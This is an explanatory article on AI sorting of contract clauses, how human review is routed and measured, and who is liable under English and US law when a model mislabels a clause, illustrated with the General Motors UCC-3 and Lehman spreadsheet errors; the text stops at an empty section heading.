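# Human review of contract clauses sorted by AI: who is liable when the model gets the category wrong

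## How a model sorts contract clauses and where the lawyer comes in

Clause classification means sorting a contract's clauses into categories such as termination, confidentiality and payment. Junior lawyers have long done this by hand, but software now does a growing share of it. The newer software runs on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) reports that the law firm Shoosmiths developed a contract review tool with Microsoft, and that Kirkland & Ellis has set aside $500 million to build its own platform.

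Using a model to sort clauses is attractive because the clauses a lawyer needs make up a small part of a contract. For *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), law students and experienced lawyers marked up 510 commercial contracts, some over a hundred pages long, for 41 kinds of clause that a lawyer would want to look at. The marked clauses made up about 10% of a contract on average, and any one category about 0.25%. *CUAD* estimates that lawyers at large US firms bill $500 to $900 an hour, and a lawyer who reads a whole contract to find one kind of clause spends nearly all of that time reading the rest of it.

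The same paper treats finding a clause as a lower level of work than "counseling", in which an experienced lawyer explains what the clause means for the client's business. Solicitors Journal's *Why Agentic AI makes human judgment more important* makes a similar distinction. It says software can spot a liability cap of one year's fees where the company's playbook (its written list of preferred terms) calls for two, but cannot by itself judge the risk in the deal. Routing connects the two levels by using the clause's label to decide who, if anyone, reads it and how closely. A clause is misrouted when a wrong or incomplete label sends it to the wrong reader or to none.

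### From document to sign-off

Many systems first split the contract into pieces. In CUAD, the pieces are paragraphs of one to five sentences, and the software checks each paragraph once per category to find which parts, if any, relate to that category. Newer systems can take in the whole contract at once, which helps when a term is in a schedule or a definition many pages from the clause it governs. In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues gave each model the whole contract and requested 26 items in a single call. They work for Onit, a legal software company, and were testing its product against rivals.

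Somebody also has to write the list of categories, and that list limits what the software can find. CUAD's 41 categories include the notice period for stopping a renewal and termination for convenience (a right to leave without giving a reason), but none covers confidentiality duties in general. Onit's 26 include both Termination and Confidentiality. A firm that used CUAD's list unchanged to review confidentiality duties would find no clauses under that heading, however good the model.

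The model then labels the clause and gives something to support the label. Older models attach a confidence score, which looks like a probability but often isn't one. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) used the difference between a model's raw score for a passage and its raw score for "no answer". The cut-off for one category was about 7.5, which is meaningless outside that model. Newer models can quote the contract instead. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) told 19 models to act as junior legal assistants and return either the sentences that answered a question or the words "no related clause". A reviewer can quickly check a quotation against the contract, but an answer of "no related clause" gives them no passage to check.

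One label is often too few. Take this invented clause:

> On termination of this Agreement the Supplier shall destroy all Customer Information within ten days, and shall keep its contents secret for two years thereafter.

The clause opens with termination, and a model limited to one label could reasonably choose that one. But the clause also limits a duty of secrecy to two years, which the person checking confidentiality terms needs to know. If "termination" is its only label, the clause is misrouted even though the label is correct. Some research datasets allow several labels per provision and others allow only one. LEDGAR, a large collection of provisions from US securities filings, appears in *Thomson* (2026) as a test with 780 categories and up to eight labels per provision, while *LexGLUE* (2021) used a cut-down version with 100 categories and one "main topic" per provision. A good score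 on the simpler version is weak evidence that a model can handle clauses like the one above.

The routing rule then uses the labels to decide which clauses a person reads. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) uses two thresholds. The software records an automatic no below the lower threshold and an automatic yes above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a person. Atri set the thresholds to automate as much as possible while keeping errors among the automatic decisions to 2% or less, and the software decided 96–98% of items without human review. Other rules route clauses by subject. *Contract2Plan* (2026), a design for purchasing departments, automatically passes routine terms such as minimum order quantities unless something is ambiguous, and sends penalty clauses with exceptions to a person or a lawyer. It also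 asks for confirmation when it has no contract text to support a value.

The reviewer is the qualified person who checks the labels of the clauses in the review queue and decides what the clauses mean. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about a related problem, sets out what an organisation should specify in advance: the evidence the reviewer sees, the competence the job needs, the permitted actions (confirm, correct, abstain or escalate), the grounds for escalating, and a log. It also treats reviewers' time as a hard limit. If no threshold keeps both the risk and the workload within bounds, the system does not qualify to run without full review, and nobody may loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors.

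The last step is sign-off, often by someone more senior. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an invented example in which a services agreement must go out by 9 p.m. A junior, working with an AI assistant, approves a liability cap that looks standard. Because the clause is on the screen, the partner notices at 7:30 that this client has its own cap structure, rewrites the clause and records why.

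### Counting the errors

A missed clause belongs to a category but did not get its label (a false negative). A wrongly flagged clause got a label that does not fit (a false positive). Suppose a set of contracts holds 1,000 clauses, of which 50 really are termination clauses, and a model produces these invented results:

| | Really termination | Not termination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled termination | 40 | 20 | 60 |
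| Not labelled termination | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of the true termination clauses that the model labelled: 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its termination labels that were right: 40 out of 60, or about 67%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 40}{2 \times 40 + 20 + 10} \approx 73\%$$

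Plain accuracy would be useless here because a model that never labelled anything would be correct on 950 clauses in 1,000, compared with 970 for this model.

F1 gives missed clauses and wrong flags equal weight, which is a weakness for this purpose. A model that finds 40 clauses, misses 10 and wrongly flags 20 has an F1 of 73%, and so does a model that finds 40, misses 20 and wrongly flags 10, although its recall is 67% rather than 80%. Liu and colleagues therefore also report F2, which gives recall more weight. The first model scores about 77% on F2 and the second about 69%.

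An organisation can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. Hendrycks and colleagues thought recall more important than precision, since the job is to find a few relevant clauses among many irrelevant ones, and worked out that precision of about 30% means reading roughly two irrelevant clauses for each relevant one. Many lawyers would accept that ratio, but it can be much worse. When Tekin set the thresholds of one older model to aim for 90% recall, the model found 2,172 of the 2,643 passages that the annotators had marked, missed the other 471, and returned 24,272 candidate passages that matched none of the marked ones.

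Recall figures from different studies may not measure the same thing. *CUAD* counts a clause as found if the words shared by the model's passage and the annotators' passage make up at least half of all the words that appear in either. *ContractEval* requires the model to cover the whole marked passage, so a quotation that stops one sentence short counts as a miss. The stricter rule is sometimes the right one for a lawyer, because the missing sentence may contain an exception to the clause.

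### What the lawyer actually reads

"Human review" can describe three quite different jobs, and the same software will support any of them.

A lawyer may read the entire contract and use the labels as an index. Or the lawyer may read only the flagged clauses, which is where most of the time saving comes from. Or the software's results may go straight into use, and a lawyer checks a sample afterwards. Product descriptions do not always make clear which of these the makers intend. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for checking non-disclosure agreements against company policy, is meant to have qualified staff review its output before any legal decision, with the reviewer "verifying and correcting a structured first-pass analysis". The company decides whether that reviewer also reads the whole agreement.

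The table above shows the difference. A lawyer who reads all 1,000 clauses has a chance to correct all 30 errors. A lawyer who reads only the 60 flagged clauses, and makes no mistakes, will correct the 20 that were wrongly flagged and raise precision to 100%. Recall will stay at 80%, because the ten missed clauses are among the 940 that the model did not label as termination. If the lawyer also reads a random sample of 94 of those 940 clauses, it will contain one of the ten on average, and about one time in three it will contain none.

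A reviewer who reads only the clauses the model flags can correct a wrong flag but never sees the clauses it failed to flag.

A lawyer can sometimes catch a clause that the model failed to flag. A flagged clause may refer to an unflagged one, and a careful reader will follow the reference. The termination specialist who receives the invented clause above may notice the two-year limit and tell a colleague. Most lawyers would also go and look if a long commercial agreement seemed to have no governing law clause. Most gaps are harder to notice, because a blank is the normal result and a wrong blank looks the same as a correct one. In CUAD's test set, which has 41 questions for each of 102 contracts, Tekin counts 2,938 questions out of 4,182 with no marked answer.

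An overall error limit does not solve this either. Only about 0.6% of the items in Atri's data were true matches, so a rule that answered "no" to everything would have an error rate of about 0.6%, within the 2% limit, while missing every clause that mattered. Atri guarded against this in training by weighting the rare matches 200 times as heavily as the rest in one version of the model. An organisation that wants protection from missed clauses has to set a limit specifically for them.

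### Who is involved, and how they can be responsible

A single review usually involves several parties. The client bears the consequences of the contract. The reviewer works through the queue, and a supervising lawyer signs off. The deploying organisation, which may be a law firm, the client's own legal department or an outside service provider, chooses the software, the categories and the routing rule. The supplier sells the software, which often runs on a model from another company, the model developer. The model developer may not know about the client.

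English law does not recognise AI as a legal person, so the model itself cannot be liable. The people and companies involved can be liable in three main ways.

A regulator can discipline a lawyer for falling short of professional standards, whether or not a client lost money. According to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*, the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, says solicitors are accountable when they use AI systems. Professional discipline applies to lawyers and, in England, their firms, but not ordinarily to software companies.

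To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by falling below the required standard, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. American malpractice law has much the same elements. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of English lawyers and judges, applied existing law to AI in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind any court, but judges have adopted the group's earlier ones. According to Mondaq's summary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*, a professional's duty to use reasonable skill and care extends to the use of AI, and the usual "but for" test of causation (whether the loss would have happened anyway) should still work.

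When the model misses a clause, each element raises its own difficulty. A lawyer plainly owes the client a duty, but a supplier who has never dealt with the client may not. Breach depends on whether a competent lawyer would have relied on the flags alone for this contract. Legal Cheek reports that the taskforce's examples of using AI wrongly include failing to identify errors in the output. That is a fair demand when a flag is wrong, but the lawyer could have found a missing flag only by reading the text the software was meant to save them from reading. Causation can also fail if the client would have signed whatever the clause said.

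The taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability between the companies in the AI supply chain, and Mondaq's *AI Liability* notes that the result will depend on the warranties, indemnities, limitations and exclusions they agreed. The client typically has an agreement with the law firm, the firm has one with the supplier, and the supplier has one with the model developer. Each agreement may cap what one party can recover from the other, so the firm can owe its client far more than it can recover from the supplier.

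Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026) asks what happens when lawyers stay personally responsible for judgements they may not have reasoned through. If the model fails to flag a clause, the clause never reaches the lawyer's review queue, so the lawyer makes no judgement about it. Who should then be responsible: the lawyer who signed off, the organisation that decided lawyers needed to review only flagged clauses, or the supplier whose software did not flag the clause?

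## How a misplaced termination or confidentiality clause causes loss

A wrong label causes loss only when somebody later lets a date pass, sends a notice or signs a deal without knowing what the contract requires. By then the review may be months or years old. The size of the loss depends on what the client would have done if it had known about the clause, so it is often much smaller than the sum in the contract.

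### A renewal term in the fees schedule

Take an invented contract. A client pays an outside contractor $100,000 a month to run its payroll, and the current term ends on 31 March 2027. The main body has a termination clause that deals with breach and insolvency. The renewal term is in Schedule 3, "Fees":

> The monthly fee shall remain $100,000 until 31 March 2027 and during each further 12-month term, for which this Agreement shall renew unless either party receives the other's written notice to end it at least 90 days before the current term expires.

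The model labels this sentence "payment", and the routing rule sends it to finance. The label is correct because the sentence sets the fee, but it doesn't cover the renewal. Someone in finance confirms the amount and sets up the monthly transfer. The lawyer who checks termination terms receives the breach and insolvency clauses and finds nothing odd in them, so nobody puts a date for the renewal in a calendar.

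Ninety days before 31 March 2027 is 31 December 2026. The contractor must receive the notice by then, so a letter posted on 30 December that arrives on 4 January is too late. In this example the client sends no notice, because its HR director plans to move to a cheaper service in April and assumes that the old contract will run out. The January, February and March invoices are for the usual $100,000, so finance has no reason to question them. In early March the HR director writes to arrange a handover, and the contractor replies with a copy of Schedule 3.

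The deadline to stop the renewal passed at the end of December. The client now has to pay $100,000 a month for another 12 months, until 31 March 2028, for a total of $1.2 million. The sentence's odd position probably won't help the client, because a business that signs a contract is generally bound by the whole document, including the schedules.

The client's loss may still be far less than $1.2 million. Damages aim to put the client where it would have been if the reviewer had found the sentence and warned it in time. So a court would compare the renewal fees with what the client would otherwise have spent:

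| What the client would have done after a timely warning | Renewal fees | Cost it would have had anyway | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, with no further use for the service | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| Moved to a provider charging $80,000 a month | $1,200,000 | $960,000 | $240,000 |
| Done the work in-house for $50,000 a month | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Renewed anyway | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $0 |

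The second row is the HR director's plan. The client overpays by $20,000 a month, but it still gets a year of payroll service and must deduct the value of that service from its loss. If the HR director has already signed with the cheaper provider, though, the client is paying for two services and can use only one. Its loss then goes back up to $1.2 million, unless it can get out of one of the contracts.

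The client must also mitigate, which means taking reasonable steps to keep the loss down. Suppose it has no use for the service and the contractor offers to release it from the contract for $400,000. If the client refuses without good reason and pays for the full year, a court can limit its damages to $400,000. Discovering the missed deadline early helps, because a contractor might well accept a notice that arrives four days late but be much less willing in March, once it has planned its staffing for the year.

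Some clients would have used the deadline to bargain. If a client could have got 10% off by threatening to leave, missing the date cost it up to $120,000, but nobody can know whether the contractor would have agreed. English courts can treat this as the loss of a chance, so a 50% chance of saving $120,000 is worth $60,000. Many American courts require the client to prove that it would probably have got the discount, and otherwise award nothing for losing it.

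### Other ways to lose money

The renewal example causes loss because the client does nothing. A wrong label can also lead a client to act when it shouldn't.

A right to terminate for cause depends on something the other side has done, usually a serious breach, while a right to terminate for convenience needs no reason. Suppose a clause lets either party leave "on 30 days' notice if the other commits a material breach and fails to remedy it". A model could label this "termination for convenience" because it contains a notice period. A manager at the client who sees only the label then gives 30 days' notice, with no breach to rely on, and stops paying. The contractor can treat this as a breach and sue for the profit it would have made over the rest of the term. A reviewer who reads the clause itself should notice the condition.

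The opposite mistake keeps a client in a contract it could have left. If the payroll client could leave on 30 days' notice but the software listed only rights to terminate for breach, five unwanted months would cost the client $500,000, less the value of the service.

A missed change-of-control clause can cause loss when a company is sold. A clause headed "Assignment" may forbid either party to transfer the contract without consent, and then add that a change in a party's ownership counts as a transfer. CUAD has separate categories for assignment and change of control, and this clause needs both. An ordinary ban on assignment does not usually matter when a buyer purchases a company's shares, because the company keeps its contracts, so the buyer's lawyers can sensibly leave clauses labelled only "assignment" until last. If the clause is in a contract with the company's biggest customer, that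 customer may be able to leave after the sale, or ask for a discount to stay. The buyer's loss is roughly the difference between what it paid and what it would have paid had it known about the customer's right to leave. It can't simply claim all the revenue from that customer.

A confidentiality duty can end early because of wording in another clause. Suppose clause 9 of a contract requires secrecy and gives no end date, but clause 20, "Consequences of termination", omits clause 9 from its list of clauses that survive the end of the contract. Read together, the two clauses suggest that the duty ends with the contract. The model correctly labels clause 9 "confidentiality" and clause 20 "termination", and the routing rule sends them to different people. The first reader sees a duty with no time limit, while the second sees a list of clause numbers and has no particular reason to think about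 secrecy.

A former contractor could then claim to be free to use the client's pricing data. A court might still decide that the parties meant the duty to continue, and English law can impose a duty of confidence without any contract. But US and UK trade-secret legislation protects information only if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the other side can argue from the lapsed duty that the holder did not. The loss is also hard to quantify, and damages cannot make the information secret again. The client's best protection is a new promise of secrecy before the contract ends, but it will only ask for one if somebody has read the two clauses together.

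The last kind of loss comes from separating a rule from its exception. Suppose clause 12 of the payroll contract caps the contractor's liability at the previous 12 months' fees, or $1.2 million, and a data protection schedule lifts the cap for leaks of personal data. The contractor leaks the staff's bank details, which costs the client $3 million. A manager at the client who has seen only clause 12 settles for $1.2 million and gives up a claim to another $1.8 million. The contractor could make the same mistake and insure itself for only $1.2 million when its liability for leaks has no limit. A second person checking only clause 12 would miss either mistake, because the first reader understood that clause correctly.

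### General Motors, JPMorgan and the third filing

Lawyers put documents in the wrong category long before they had language models. *In Re: Motors Liquidation Company* (2015), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, concerns an especially expensive mistake that people made and other people reviewed.

General Motors raised about $300 million in 2001 through a "synthetic lease", in effect a loan secured on 12 pieces of real estate. In 2006 it borrowed about $1.5 billion from a different group of lenders under an unrelated term loan. JPMorgan was the agent for both groups. The term loan had 28 UCC-1s, public forms that lenders in the US file to protect their security against other creditors. A form called a UCC-3 can end that protection. By far the most important UCC-1 was filed in Delaware and covered equipment and fixtures at 42 General Motors facilities.

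In September 2008 General Motors asked its law firm, Mayer Brown, to prepare the papers for paying off the synthetic lease. A partner gave the work to an associate, who asked a paralegal to search for UCC-1s recorded against General Motors in Delaware. The paralegal, who did not know the transaction or the purpose of the search, found three filings. Two belonged to the synthetic lease, and the third was the main filing for the term loan. Mayer Brown put all three on the closing checklist and drafted a UCC-3 for each.

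Several people then had a chance to catch the mistake. Mayer Brown sent the checklist and drafts to a JPMorgan managing director who had signed the term loan documents for the bank, and to JPMorgan's own law firm, Simpson Thacher. A lawyer there replied "Nice job on the documents" and asked for one small wording change. The same lawyer later approved an escrow agreement that listed the three filings by number. General Motors repaid the lease on 30 October 2008, and all three UCC-3s went on the public record. The mistake came to light only after General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009.

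The third filing was, in effect, wrongly flagged, so every reviewer had the wrong item in front of them. But it appeared on the list as "6416808 4", and a reviewer couldn't tell from that number which loan it belonged to without looking up the filing itself. The later reviews all started from Mayer Brown's list, so having another person read it would probably have added little protection.

According to the lenders' complaint in a later lawsuit, a second paralegal at Mayer Brown noticed that the term loan filing did not belong and told the associate, who ignored the warning. The court in that lawsuit accepted the allegation only to decide whether the claim could go ahead. The Second Circuit, however, wrote that nobody noticed the error. If the allegation is true, the firm's review found the error, but the firm had no rule requiring someone to resolve a warning before the papers went out.

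JPMorgan argued that the filing had no effect because nobody had meant to give up the security for the term loan. The bankruptcy court agreed. On appeal, the Second Circuit asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether a lender must intend to release the particular security, or only approve the filing that releases it. The Delaware court answered that approving the filing is enough. It reasoned that if lenders could escape their mistaken filings, they would have "little incentive to ensure the accuracy of the information" in them. The Second Circuit then held that JPMorgan had approved this filing, because the bank and its lawyers had reviewed the draft, knew that Mayer Brown would file it and raised no objection.

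The review left JPMorgan worse off because it missed the error and supplied the approval that made the filing effective. The ruling concerns a statute on public filings and does not decide whether any lawyer was negligent. But a client that signs a contract after a poor review is in a similar position, because the other party can usually enforce the terms whether or not anyone read them.

### Who could recover the loss

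More than 400 lenders on the term loan were at risk. General Motors had repaid them in July 2009 on the bankruptcy court's order, but its other creditors kept the right to challenge the lenders' security. After the Second Circuit's decision, those creditors tried to recover the money. Two pension funds among the lenders sued Mayer Brown. In *Oakland Police & Fire Retirement System v. Mayer Brown, LLP*, the Seventh Circuit dismissed the claim because, as Judge Hamilton (2017) explained, the firm owed the lenders no duty of care under Illinois law.

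The funds first pointed out that JPMorgan was a Mayer Brown client in other matters. The court replied that a lawyer's duty extends only to the work the client has asked for, and that a firm could hardly act for General Motors while also looking after the bank on the other side. The funds then argued that Mayer Brown had taken on a duty to the lenders by drafting the documents. The court answered that someone has to write the first draft in every deal, and that the lenders' side had its own lawyers to check it. Finally, the funds argued that General Motors had hired Mayer Brown mainly to influence JPMorgan. The court found that General Motors had hired the firm for its own benefit, to get its property released.

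Hamilton thought JPMorgan and Simpson Thacher seemed "the most obvious defendants", but the funds had not sued them. Under the decision, Mayer Brown owed the lenders no duty, even though it made the original mistake. It did owe a duty to General Motors, but the mistake had freed General Motors' property from a security interest, so it is hard to see what General Motors lost.

If a seller's law firm misses a change-of-control clause during contract review, the buyer will usually have no claim against that firm and must seek compensation from its own lawyers. Illinois makes an exception for formal opinion letters, which a lawyer writes at a client's direction for someone else to rely on. A firm that gives the other side a signed report on the contracts is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only shares drafts.

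The litigation lasted about ten years. Hals (2019) reported in *Long fight over error in JPMorgan loan to GM settles* that the lenders and hundreds of investors agreed to pay $231 million, mainly to benefit General Motors' unsecured creditors. That is about 15% of the original loan. In June, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court (2019) approved the settlement, whose parties included JPMorgan and Simpson Thacher. Its order also gave the lenders claims against the trusts that were paying General Motors' creditors, which should have recovered some of the money. The order barred almost everyone who had not signed the settlement from suing over the same events, including for a contribution to the cost.

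### Lehman, Barclays and the hidden rows

When Barclays bought Lehman Brothers' US assets in September 2008, the contracts were labelled correctly until somebody reformatted the spreadsheet that listed them. Computerworld's *Excel error gives Barclays too much Lehman* describes the mistake, based on a motion that Barclays' law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, later filed in court. At 7:48 p.m. on 18 September, three days after Lehman's bankruptcy, the firm received the spreadsheet, which had almost 1,000 rows, and had to convert it to a PDF for the court's website before midnight. Hidden rows contained 179 contracts marked "N", meaning that Barclays did not want them. Computerworld reports that Barclays sent the file, while the ABA Journal's *Excel Error by a Cleary Gottlieb Associate Alters Lehman Asset Deal* attributes it to a Lehman representative.

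A first-year associate found the rows hard to read and resized them all at once, which made the hidden ones visible. *Hidden spreadsheet rows hit Barclays with toxic Lehman contracts* (Stokdyk, 2008) quotes a declaration in which he said he had not known about the hidden rows, or that they would appear "without the original designations". He had also deleted several columns that the final document did not need, probably including the one with the "N" marks. The firm sent the PDF to the court at 11:37 p.m.

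Above the Law's *The Case For Sleep* (2008) reports that the sale closed on 22 September with the 179 unwanted contracts still on the list. The lawyers found the mistake on 1 October. Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets* reports that Barclays posted a corrected list and notified the parties affected. Cleary Gottlieb asked the court to confirm that the 179 contracts were not part of the closing.

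Two associates worked on the document, but none of the press accounts mentions anyone comparing the PDF with the original. Someone without legal training could have compared the number of contracts in the PDF with the number Barclays had chosen to buy, and found 179 too many. The same check would work when an organisation exports a model's labels from one program to another. There was very little time, however, and Judge Peck called the sale "hurried, at times harried" in a later opinion on other disputes about it.

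The episode is weaker evidence about who pays. Cleary Gottlieb asked for relief for "mistake or excusable neglect", and the press accounts do not report a ruling. If the court had refused, Barclays would not have faced the problem that defeated the General Motors lenders, because it was the client of the firm that made the mistake. It would still have had to prove its loss on each contract, since some of the 179 may have been worth as much to it as they cost.

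## The view that the reviewing lawyer answers

If a client misses a renewal deadline because nobody warned it, the client will usually blame the lawyer it paid to review the contract. On this view, the client is right whether the lawyer overlooked the clause or relied on software that missed it.

A label identifies the subject of a clause but not its effect, which is what the client needs to know. Suppose a contractor earns a $50,000 fee "on termination", and the contract expires at the end of its term. Whether the client owes the fee depends on how the rest of the contract uses "termination", and two competent lawyers could disagree. The client pays a lawyer to choose an answer, and to compensate the client if the choice was careless.

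Software can't make that promise, because it has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law* includes Browning's article *Robot Lawyers Don't Have Disciplinary Hearings—Real Lawyers Do*. If lawyers could escape a claim by blaming the software, the client would have to pursue a supplier it had never dealt with, over a product it didn't choose. The client usually can't test the software, decide how far to rely on it or insure against mistakes, but the lawyer can.

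English courts took a similar view long before AI contract review. In *County Personnel v Alan R Pulver* (1987), an employment agency took an underlease (a lease from someone who is also a tenant). Under an unusual clause, whenever the landlord's own rent rose, the agency's rent rose by the same percentage. The agency's solicitors did not warn it about this, and the Court of Appeal found them negligent. The agency could have read the clause itself, but it had hired solicitors to tell it what such clauses would do.

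### Competence and communication in the United States

Nearly all US states base their rules of conduct for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Model Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to be competent, which includes being thorough. An official comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of technology. Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed, consult them about how the work will be done, and explain enough for them to make informed decisions. Breaking a rule doesn't automatically entitle the client to damages, but a court can treat it as evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care.

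In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee let lawyers choose their level of review but held them fully responsible for their work whatever they choose. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to review and summarise many long contracts need not read them all if they have already read a smaller set themselves and found the tool's summaries of it accurate. The committee added that a tool built for legal work, or for one narrow task, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good reason from past experience to rely on it.

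A lawyer can be responsible for the work without guaranteeing that it is free of errors. A client who sues for negligence still has to show that the lawyer was careless, and a lawyer who ran the committee's test properly has a reasonable defence.

The committee also told lawyers to consult the client when a tool's output will influence a significant decision, because the client would want to know whether the lawyer is using independent judgement or deferring to the tool. Letting a contract renew could easily be such a decision.

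Four months later, Mississippi's ethics committee adopted the passage on checking in the Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024). The committee reasoned that the tools would be pointless if lawyers had to repeat all the work by other means. It told lawyers to treat a tool's output like the work of a junior, and to "trust but verify". It asked for less communication with clients than the ABA had, requiring no specific disclosure of routine use unless the client is paying for the tool, confidential information is at risk, or a court or other rule requires it. The committee did not consider whether a client should know that nobody will read most of its contract. A Mississippi lawyer would be unwise to take this omission as permission not to tell the client, since the state's Rule 1.4 requires reasonable consultation about how the lawyer will do the work.

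The Florida Bar had already addressed the subject in January 2024. Its *Ethics Opinion 24-1* (2024) makes lawyers responsible for their work product and professional judgement, and requires them to develop policies and practices to verify that they use AI ethically. None of these opinions binds a court. JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* describes the ABA's formal opinions as persuasive only, Florida marks its own as advisory, and Mississippi's committee has no power to rule on questions of law.

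The passage on familiar tools has drawn strong criticism, notably in the National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026). Its writer argues that past experience with a tool is a poor reason to check it less, because suppliers keep changing their products, and notes that the ABA committee itself called these tools "a rapidly moving target". The committee also cited a Stanford study in which even legal research tools designed for lawyers gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time.

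The article is mainly about invented court cases, which a lawyer can catch by looking up every citation. A missed clause is harder to catch because there is nothing to look up. The writer's general rule is to treat all output as unverified until a lawyer has confirmed it, which would mean reading every unflagged clause. For contracts, though, the writer accepts testing on a subset as a basis for limited triage or a first pass. The test should be recent, suit the risk of the matter, and use the same tool, settings and kind of document as the real review. The ABA committee's example doesn't mention any of these conditions or the consequences of missing a provision.

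A small test can also mislead. Suppose a tool misses one renewal term in ten, and the lawyer tests it on contracts that contain ten renewal terms. The tool has about a 35% chance of finding all ten, in which case the lawyer will overestimate its accuracy despite having read every test contract.

### The UK taskforce's statement

English law has no equivalent of Formal Opinion 512 with an example so close to clause classification. It does have the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The taskforce limited the statement to harm that nobody caused deliberately.

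The statement doesn't bind any court. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the taskforce's warning that readers should not rely on it for "any particular circumstances". The statement is still likely to influence judges, because few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts.

The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", but AI has no legal personality. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains how this affects vicarious liability, the rule that makes one person, usually an employer, pay for another person's wrong. The rule requires that other person to be a legal person who is liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* says the analysis is the same as for any other mistake by staff. A client whose renewal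 term went missing therefore can't succeed just by proving that the software missed it. The client normally has to show that a person or company chose the wrong tool, failed to test it, or relied on it too heavily.

The taskforce gives several examples of such failures by professionals. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's view that a professional who doesn't oversee an AI system's outputs "is likely to be found negligent". The taskforce says professionals should also investigate a system before using it for clients, check that it has been tested enough for the task, and be able to explain at least broadly to the client how it works. Flenley's *Artificial intelligence and lawyers’ negligence* asks whether courts should judge legal work done by AI by the standard of a competent human solicitor or by a different test. The taskforce keeps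 the ordinary standard, and Mills & Reeve comment that AI does not lower it.

A person with a "non-delegable" duty is liable even if they carefully chose someone else to do the work. The taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The reported examples don't include a law firm. Courts have mostly kept these duties for people who depend on the defendant for their safety, so a company that buys contract review would struggle to rely on one. The company will usually have a contract with the firm anyway.

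Proving causation may be easier in contract review than in many other uses of AI. The client can argue that it would not have sent the notice if the lawyer had read Schedule 3 and warned it, without having to explain why the model chose the label "payment". If the model's behaviour does matter, experts can run the same contract through it again. A&O Shearman also notes that a court may draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty.

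The "but for" test works badly when two parties are both careless. Suppose one firm fails to report the renewal date, and another, which the client pays to track deadlines, has set up no calendar. The reviewing firm can argue that nobody would have recorded the date anyway, and the other can argue that it never received a date to record. English law sometimes allows a claim against a defendant who made a "material contribution" to the harm, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to cases involving AI. It also discusses *Fairchild* (2002), in which workers with an asbestos cancer could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused it, and the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have not used *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so it is unlikely to help a client with a missed clause.

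A court can also reduce damages, but not eliminate them, if the person who suffered the loss was partly at fault. This is called contributory negligence. The taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is dangerous and avoidable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's other examples, which are users who ignore instructions and warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear.

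The taskforce did leave room for claims against developers. A&O Shearman reports that the maker of a tool for a specific job may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for the human user to detect. Many missed clauses would meet those conditions. The maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe that duty, because the model has so many uses that a particular one may be hard to foresee. In rare cases, a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" that others misuse. Strict liability for defective products, which doesn't require fault, is unlikely to cover software supplied on its own.

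Liability also depends on how much a person supervises the system. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless such acts were unforeseeable. But A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thought courts might struggle to make providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. In contract review, a lawyer is supposed to supervise the software, so when something goes wrong the court will look closely at what that lawyer did.

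### Who counts as a qualified reviewer

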